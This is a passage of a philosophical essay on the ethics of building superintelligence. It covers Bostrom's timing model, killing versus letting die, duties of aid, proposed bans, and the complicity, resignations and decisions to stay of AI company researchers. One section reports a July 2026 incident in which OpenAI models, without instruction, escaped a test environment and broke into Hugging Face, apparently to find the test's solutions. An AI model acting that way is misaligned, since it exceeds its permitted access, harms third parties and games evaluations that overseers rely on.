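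The last column of the table adds 100 billion future people, about as many as will be born in the next 750 years at present rates. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, so a much smaller reduction in its risk would justify a delay. On the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by one in a billion.

Not everyone will accept the last column. On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having existed, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills. But this view still favours waiting a year to build a superintelligence, even one that would prevent every death, if waiting lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

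Counting future people can also be a reason against delay. If waiting a year slightly raised the risk of extinction, perhaps because of a war that a superintelligence would have prevented, the harm to future people could easily outweigh everything else. The more future people there are, the less the 30 million deaths affect the comparison, and the more it depends on whether waiting makes humanity safer.

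### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model makes a similar comparison for people now alive. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. Let *p* be the initial risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

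(1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results, some of which are below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
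| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come from fairly slow progress in safety research. If the research achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting for it, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year. Launching at the start would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2% of the population, and the best wait is short.

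But 2.5% of 8 billion is 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. The figure is high because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, and an average of 40 years left then implies a 1 in 40 chance. At the real rate of 0.75%, the first year's loss would be about 0.6%, and the formula gives an optimal wait of more than eleven years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Still, the advice to launch within a year seems to come largely from this simplification.

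Other assumptions favour speed. If life after the launch would be twice as good, and people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch immediately in the same case. He advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the technology should be developed quickly, perhaps with a pause of a few months or years before full deployment. He thinks safety research will progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

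A critic in the forum discussion objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Replying to a different commenter, Bostrom says the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he wouldn't argue that it is correct. If so, his paper gives one reason for speed, and anyone claiming that Alice had a duty to hurry would still have to show that this reason outweighs the interests of everyone who might live later.

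### Doing harm and allowing it

Even if delaying advanced AI leads to deaths, it doesn't follow that Alice killed anyone by keeping her money. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull him out. If they are right, her omission, if wrong, is still less serious than murder.

The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but as he walks in, the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, even though he only let the boy die.

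But both men want the boy dead, and Jones could have saved him by lifting his head out of the water. The example shows that letting someone die is sometimes as bad as killing, but not that it usually is. Alice doesn't want anybody to die, and there is no particular person she could easily save.

Andreessen accuses people who prevent an AI from existing, which is different from not helping to build one. Someone who parks across the road to stop an ambulance does more than fail to drive it, and if the patient dies, we may well say that the person who blocked the road killed him. A government that banned a safe, life-saving AI might be open to a similar charge, but Alice has not blocked anything.

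The charge against the government also depends on the AI being safe. If the ambulance has no brakes and is heading for a crowd, it may be right to stop it, even though the patient inside will die. Medicine regulators make this sort of choice when they withhold a new drug until the trials are over, and some people die whom the drug would have saved. We can criticise the regulators for being too slow, but it would be absurd to call them murderers for checking whether the drug was safe.

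### How much aid a person owes

Alice might still have failed in a duty to help people. Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for a demanding duty of this kind in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). If you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer thinks this is because we ought to prevent very bad things when we can without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He argues that it makes no difference whether the person in danger is far away, or whether many others could help instead.

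Taken strictly, Singer's principle requires people to keep giving until giving more would hurt them about as much as it helped others. That could easily take all of their disposable income, so Roko's agent demands no more than Singer has defended. Singer also offers a weaker principle, under which we may stop before sacrificing anything morally significant, but even this would require most of us to give much more than we do.

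Samuel Scheffler tried to limit the duty by arguing that people may give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. On his view, Alice may pay her sister's rent or study the violin even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Singer's defenders can answer that we wouldn't accept this excuse from someone who let the child drown because he was late for a violin lesson. But a duty to give away all spare income never ends, so it takes up far more of a person's life than a ten-minute rescue.

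Liam Murphy suggested that each of us has to do only as much as would be fair if everyone did their part. Suppose a safe AI needs $100 billion and a billion people can afford to contribute equally. Alice's fair share is then $100, however little the others give. This would rule out Roko's demand. But if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, saving just one child doesn't seem good enough.

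Even if Singer is right, his principle doesn't by itself require Alice to give her money to AI. If she gives everything to buy malaria nets, she has done all that the principle could require, unless AI was clearly a better use of the money. Roko's agent would punish her anyway. A defender of the accusation therefore has to show that paying for AI would save more lives than paying for nets, not just that it might save some.

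### When helping might do harm

In the pond case, you know that pulling the child out will help her, but Alice doesn't know that her money will help anyone. If a superintelligence worked and prevented 30 million deaths a year, a donation that brought it forward by one minute would be a great gift, because it would prevent about 57 deaths.

But suppose the same donation also raised the risk of extinction by hurrying the work. With 8 billion people alive, an increase of only 1 in 140 million would lose as many lives, on average, as the minute saved. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so Alice can't tell whether her gift would save 57 people or cause more deaths than it prevented. If future people count, an even smaller increase would make the gift harmful.

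She might try to avoid the problem by funding only safety research, but *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post by Binder, suggests that this can also go wrong. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might sometimes raise the danger, presumably because people who would otherwise have waited decide to go ahead. Safety research may still be worth funding, but the example makes it harder to say that everyone who didn't fund it did wrong.

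Alice's money might also make no difference. If a company can easily raise what it needs from investors, her donation changes who pays but not when the machine is built. A researcher who could solve a problem that nobody else can has a stronger reason to help than Alice does, but also has more power to do harm.

None of this excuses laziness. If something could save millions of lives, people with time and money have some reason to find out whether they can help. But if Alice looked into the question honestly and concluded that her money would do more good elsewhere, it would be unfair to blame her for the deaths, even if she was wrong.

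### The case for a prohibition

Many people believe there is a duty not to build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

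The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States.

The earlier arithmetic makes the safety condition easy to defend. If a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, which is more than thirteen years of deaths at the present rate. The developers would also be causing harm, whereas someone who waits mostly allows existing diseases to cause it. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a launch would need a much better balance of benefit to risk than the break-even figures suggest.

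Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a global ban backed by a treaty of unlimited duration because, as Bostrom describes their view, they think disaster is almost certain. If they are right, delay would cause far fewer deaths than claimed, because a launch with, for example, a 95% risk of extinction would have only a 1 in 20 chance of saving anyone.

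The condition about public support concerns consent. The surgery comparison leaves out that a patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who drugged her and operated without asking would do wrong even if the odds were good. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper AI accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's paper considers, and he writes about his chances of reaching 65 before AI kills him.

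But a ban would also affect people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. An 85-year-old woman who would gladly take the risk might say that younger and healthier voters are making her die for their safety. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports polling in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That is a large majority, but it isn't the consent of everyone affected.

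Her complaint would be stronger if the prohibition stopped all medical uses of AI, but the statement is about superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute says that AI tools could help solve pressing problems. This distinction also weakens Andreessen's claim that any deceleration leads to deaths, since a country could ban superintelligence and still use narrower systems to look for cures. But some systems would be hard to classify, and a badly drafted ban might stop useful research.

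Better medicine would also reduce the harm done by waiting. In one of Bostrom's examples, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. He thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most of us could expect to live long enough to benefit. So someone who cares only about people now alive could consistently support both faster medical research and a long delay.

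Bostrom worries mainly about how governments would carry out pauses. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computers would keep improving during a ban, so AI might advance more suddenly afterwards than if it had never stopped. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a dangerous amount of surveillance. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. For the same reason, it may be too short, and he says the leading companies are now only a few months apart.

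These worries count against particular ways of stopping, and they might make a ban unwise. But they don't show that it is permissible for a company to launch a machine it believes has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each developer can follow a duty not to launch such a machine without waiting for a treaty, though some will say that a more reckless rival would then launch first.

A permanent ban is harder to defend. Existential risk includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so by the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, never building advanced technology could be nearly as bad as extinction. The October statement avoids this objection in principle by setting conditions for ending the ban. But the ban might still never end, because people could dispute whether there is "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in", and those who are doing well may always prefer to wait a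 little longer.

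## Responsibility for taking part in AI development

A company that launches a superintelligence it knows to be dangerous will rely on the work of thousands of people, most of whom had no say in the launch. Suppose Alice is now a researcher at such a company, the launch is wrong, and the machine kills people. She might say that somebody else would have done her job, that her part was tiny, that she meant no harm, that the machine was coming anyway, or that nobody could have controlled it.

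Philosophers have examined most of these defences in the cases of bombing raids, weapons research and factory farms. They call the subject complicity, which means being responsible for a wrong because one contributed to what others did. Most of this work predates today's AI companies, so it needs some adjustment to apply to Alice.

### Being replaceable

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

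It isn't always true that someone else would have done the same work. If an AI researcher resigns and her company needs six months to find someone equally good, it loses half a year of her work. If it hires that person from a rival, the rival has a gap to fill. These vacancies end only when somebody enters the field who would otherwise have done something else, or when a post stays empty. Geoffrey Hinton was probably harder to replace than most researchers, because he worked on neural networks when few people thought them promising.

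Suppose an AI researcher is right that someone equally good would quickly replace them if they refused to do the work. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover acknowledges that if only consequences matter and refusing changes nothing, it is hard to see the point of refusing. But he warns that people who reason this way tend to overlook side effects, such as the influence of one person's refusal on others.

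Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that weakens the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died without their shot. If that cleared them both, nobody would be responsible for killing him, which is absurd. Similarly, a hired killer is still responsible even if the gang would otherwise have hired someone else.

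So Alice is responsible for what she does even if she is replaceable. But being replaceable affects what she would achieve by refusing, which can matter to whether she should take the job. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the post down, a keener chemist will take it and push the research harder. Williams objected that utilitarians find it obvious that George should accept, because they give no special weight to George himself doing work he abhors.

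George's argument is better than Hinton's because George would make a positive difference by working slowly. A safety-minded AI researcher who is the best engineer on her team may instead speed up the work she fears. She also can't claim both that her work changes nothing and that it makes the machine safer, unless her safety work is harder to replace than the rest of her work.

### Small contributions

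Even if nobody would replace her, Alice is one of thousands of people working on AI. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom used to cause one victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks they all still act wrongly. In his view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

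Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that we can often condemn an act that seems to make no difference without looking at the whole set of similar acts. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order. If you don't know whether you are that customer, you have a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

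AI research could involve similar thresholds. Most weeks of work may leave the launch date and the level of danger unchanged, while a few matter a great deal. A 10% risk that AI kills everyone can illustrate what this could mean for one person. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the risk is above 10% within the next decade, according to IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

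As in the earlier example of a risky launch, a 10% risk means 800 million expected deaths. If 20,000 people contribute equally to creating this risk, each adds a risk of 1 in 200,000, or 40,000 expected deaths. Alice's own effect is smaller if other people would have done part of her work without her.

| Share of Alice's work that others would have done anyway | Risk she adds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
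| None | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 20 million | 400 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 2 billion | 4 |

Even someone who is 99% replaceable would add 400 expected deaths. That is far more than we would let anyone risk for an interesting career, so a contribution can be very serious even when it is a tiny share of the whole.

The figures assume that Alice contributes an average amount. Mark Budolfson has criticized arguments like Kagan's on the grounds that real supply chains have slack, so one purchase may have much less than the average chance of changing an order. An AI company may have slack too. If it has more ideas than computers to test them on, one more researcher may add almost nothing. But a single insight could matter far more than the average contribution.

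The table also leaves out any lives that her work might save by making useful technology available sooner. If she works on safety and lowers the risk by 1 in 20 million, she prevents 400 expected deaths. Expected deaths do not measure guilt, since someone who adds four of them through a remote risk has not done anything like murdering four people.

Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it couldn't make a difference, as long as the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. In one of Parfit's cases, thousands of people each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men, and no single pint gives any man a noticeably bigger drink. On Nefsky's view, adding a pint isn't pointless as long as the cart might still leave with too little water.

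Nefsky's account also seems to apply to refusing. A resignation or public objection could help prevent a reckless launch if the launch might otherwise go ahead partly because too few people objected. Alice would then have a reason to object even if she could never show that her objection lowered the risk.

### Intention and degrees of complicity

Alice might say that she only wanted to cure diseases. That motive makes her better than someone who wanted people to die, but it may not clear her of responsibility. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that no single crew made much difference. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, even one who hated killing civilians, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

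Alice likewise intends to do her part in building a superintelligence. But the airmen's project was to destroy a city, whereas her company wants a machine that doesn't kill anyone. She is more like a builder who helps put up a tower in a hurry, on foundations that the whole crew distrusts. If it collapses, the builders share responsibility for their recklessness, though none of them wanted it to fall. A cook in the company canteen has a weaker connection to the project, since she can do her job without caring what the company builds.

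Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin work out how complicity comes in degrees in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They express blame for contributing to someone else's wrong roughly as

(*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*),

where *R* is how responsible the person is for her own act, *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much she contributes to it, and *S* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* depends on whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was contributing to. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula has sensible implications. If she doesn't share the purpose, *S* is zero and she can still be to blame for her contribution. If she blamelessly knew nothing, *R* is zero and so is the blame.

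Investors can be complicit too. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus set out warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A buyer who read those pages can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk, even though companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

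A person who bought a few shares contributed almost nothing, and another buyer would have bought them otherwise. Someone who later buys shares from another investor doesn't give the company any money directly. A fund that invests billions bears more responsibility, because it could make its investment conditional on safety measures.

Lepora and Goodin also think being complicit can sometimes be right. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled. The agencies had to choose between staying, which helped the killers, and leaving, which meant abandoning hungry people. An aid worker who stays in such a camp may be right to do so and still bear some responsibility for helping the killers.

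The comparison with refugee aid agencies is probably the most sympathetic way to think about a researcher who works on safety inside a company she considers reckless. It is imperfect, though, because the agencies hadn't created the danger to the refugees, while her employer is building the machine she hopes to protect people from.

### Whether inevitability is an excuse

The claim that AI is inevitable could mean that if one company stops developing it, others will carry on. It could also mean that people can no more stop AI than they can stop an eclipse, but this is less plausible because people have to build AI.

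Suppose five companies would each stop developing AI if the other four did. Each predicts that the others will carry on, so all five carry on. As a group, they can't use these predictions as an excuse, because their own conduct made the predictions true. Similarly, five men who rob a shop can't excuse themselves by saying that each was sure the other four would do it without him.

Each company could still say that its own withdrawal would not have stopped the rest. This is Hinton's excuse, and it has the same limits. If rivals would have built the machine anyway, that doesn't explain why Alice built it, just as the idle chip in the Frankfurt-style example doesn't explain Jones's vote. A company also can't claim that it had no choice if it never tried to find out whether its rivals would stop.

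In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The same essay warns against treating doom as inevitable, which Amodei calls "a false and self-fulfilling belief". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this warning and complains that Amodei also says others will go ahead regardless, a belief that can also be self-fulfilling (Mowshowitz's longer criticism is in *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

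Hundreds of employees at two rival companies, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter about military uses of AI. They claimed that officials were trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

A broader letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of AI development deliberately.

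The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz considers this one of the letter's strengths, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about when to act, as some signatories did. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

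For a junior researcher, signing is a reasonable way to make the prediction less likely to come true. She shows people at other companies that she would accept a slowdown, though her signature is also evidence that she knew about the danger. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, but they have some control over how fast their own companies move, so a request to the government doesn't settle what they should do themselves.

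That September, Amodei went further and published an essay calling for slower progress. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind then expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Expressing support doesn't commit a company to much, but it gave rivals less reason to assume that nobody else would stop. That prediction looks stronger as a claim about governments.

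In Defector, Albert Burneko connects the industry's attitude with the basilisk. He thinks people in the industry who warn about AI mostly want everyone to stop asking whether to build it and start asking how. He sees the same mistake in believers in the basilisk, who react to an imagined future as if it had already happened. He has a point, since the popular version of the basilisk also takes the agent's arrival for granted. But he goes too far in saying that insiders overwhelmingly don't want AI slowed, because more than a thousand of them had already asked for the means to slow it.

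### The responsibility gap

Alice's last defence is that the machine learned to do things nobody had taught it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. The makers of an ordinary machine usually have that control. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, and he thinks it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. He calls this a responsibility gap, and he doesn't think society can realistically avoid it by giving up such machines.

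An incident in July 2026 looks like an example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Without being told to, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the solutions to the test.

But OpenAI had set the models to attack software, and The Decoder reports that one of them was an unreleased model that refused fewer requests than usual. The company could have seen that the test needed strong barriers without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

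Developers therefore remain answerable for the risks they foresaw, even if they could not foresee the details. This reply is especially strong for superintelligence because its developers have said they may not be able to control it. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means making such a machine reliably do what people intend. If the company launched one without a plan, it could hardly cite the machine's unpredictability as an excuse.

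Matthias may still be right about some cases. If developers took every sensible precaution and a machine then did harm of a kind nobody could have imagined, perhaps no one would deserve blame. The law could still require the company to pay, as many legal systems require the keeper of a wild animal to pay for the harm it causes even if the keeper was careful.

Amodei proposes a more lenient rule, under which AI companies are responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Liability cannot compensate anyone for extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that companies should remain liable but doubts that liability can ensure safety by itself.

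### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

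Coxon's accusation was about joining the AI race at all, a decision he thought nobody should make in a private company's chat channels. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. But he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners later.

He gave two reasons for leaving. At first he simply thought, "I can't be part of this anymore." This reason is close to Williams's point about George, and it doesn't depend on whether leaving does any good. He then decided that a public resignation might be useful.

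Coxon's resignation may have had some influence. His post drew more than 125 million views, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report a surge in public attention to AI risk, which they say company heads fuelled by calling for a slowdown. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a poll in which 64% of people thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. However, the poll is weak evidence of Coxon's influence, because it is dated 9 September, the day after he resigned, and critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions.

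Anthropic can hire someone else to do pretraining, but the replacement can't undo the publicity, so Hinton's excuse counts less against a public resignation than against a quiet one. Still, few people who resign can expect an audience of that size. Several researchers had left with similar warnings before. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the new development was that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

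Resigning doesn't cancel what Coxon already contributed. For comparison, section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code lets an accomplice escape criminal liability if he ends his part before the crime and also undoes the effect of his help, warns the police in time, or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the crime. Coxon can't undo what he taught the models, but he gave a warning.

Burneko wondered whether Coxon had given back the money he made. Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Giving up the profits doesn't repair the harm, if there is any, but it removes one reason to doubt his motives.

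### The case for staying

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic. He said that the company was "trying its best" and that current models could not cause extinction. Critics like Burneko find it absurd to predict a catastrophe and keep working for the company that might cause it.

A high risk can also be a reason to stay. A doctor doesn't leave a hospital because its patients are very ill. If Hubinger's research makes a catastrophe less likely, it is worth more when the risk is 10% than when it is 0.1%. The comparison fails if Hubinger's presence also helps the company build AI faster, for example by attracting talented people who would not work somewhere that neglected safety.

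In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's role as a company in developing AI. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

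In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says more about his own reasons for taking part in AI development. He recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". His answer was that the danger depends on how people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds on a roll of the dice. He argues that a careful company could develop safety methods that others copy and show that a company can act responsibly and still succeed. He calls this a race to the top. When job candidates chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became more interested in the practice.

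Amodei claims that Anthropic could reduce the total risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist, so his argument doesn't depend on the company being replaceable. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

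### The case for leaving

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, applied the same test and reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter published in November, about three months after he left, he explains that he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" (Zarkesh, 2026). He thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the technology, giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also thinks its distrust of rivals and of China made cooperation harder.

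Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and the extra speed raises it by 2. The world is then safer with the company than without it, but more dangerous if the figures are reversed. Amodei and Zarkesh could agree on every principle and still disagree about these numbers, which nobody knows how to measure.

People who have to guess are likely to guess in their own favour. Zarkesh describes this happening at Anthropic, which justifies its speed partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, and so has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. For its employees, he writes, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he didn't see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left. Money can have the same effect, and nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have been millionaires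 since the share sale, according to The Week.

Someone who left can be biased too, since it is comforting to believe that a sacrifice was justified. Zarkesh gives Anthropic credit for accepting embedded evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. But he also describes a strategy that kept moving toward advancing AI capabilities. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see advancing it as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

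This history makes it harder to rely on Amodei's promise to stop if he changes his mind. An employee who accepts the case for staying could protect herself by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company launching a model over its safety team's objections. She can still ignore the list later, but it will be harder to do so without noticing.

Mowshowitz rejects the race to the top for a different reason. He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company doesn't have to lead in order to set an example.

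Other people have left for narrower reasons. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV, he first got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. When this failed, he wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". He could say that staying was no longer useful because he had already tried to change the policy from inside.

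Vie McCoy gave a similar reason for resigning from OpenAI on 4 December. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026), McCoy described fearing that humanity was on course to lose control of its future permanently, and beginning to feel that the work was "no longer helping". Someone who stays in order to help has to be willing to notice when their work has stopped helping.

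Those who stay also learn things that outsiders can't. The Hill reported on a 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that, without effective government oversight of the companies, they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They added that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. A researcher who says she is staying to make AI safer, but has promised never to warn anyone outside the company, has given up one of the best reasons to stay.
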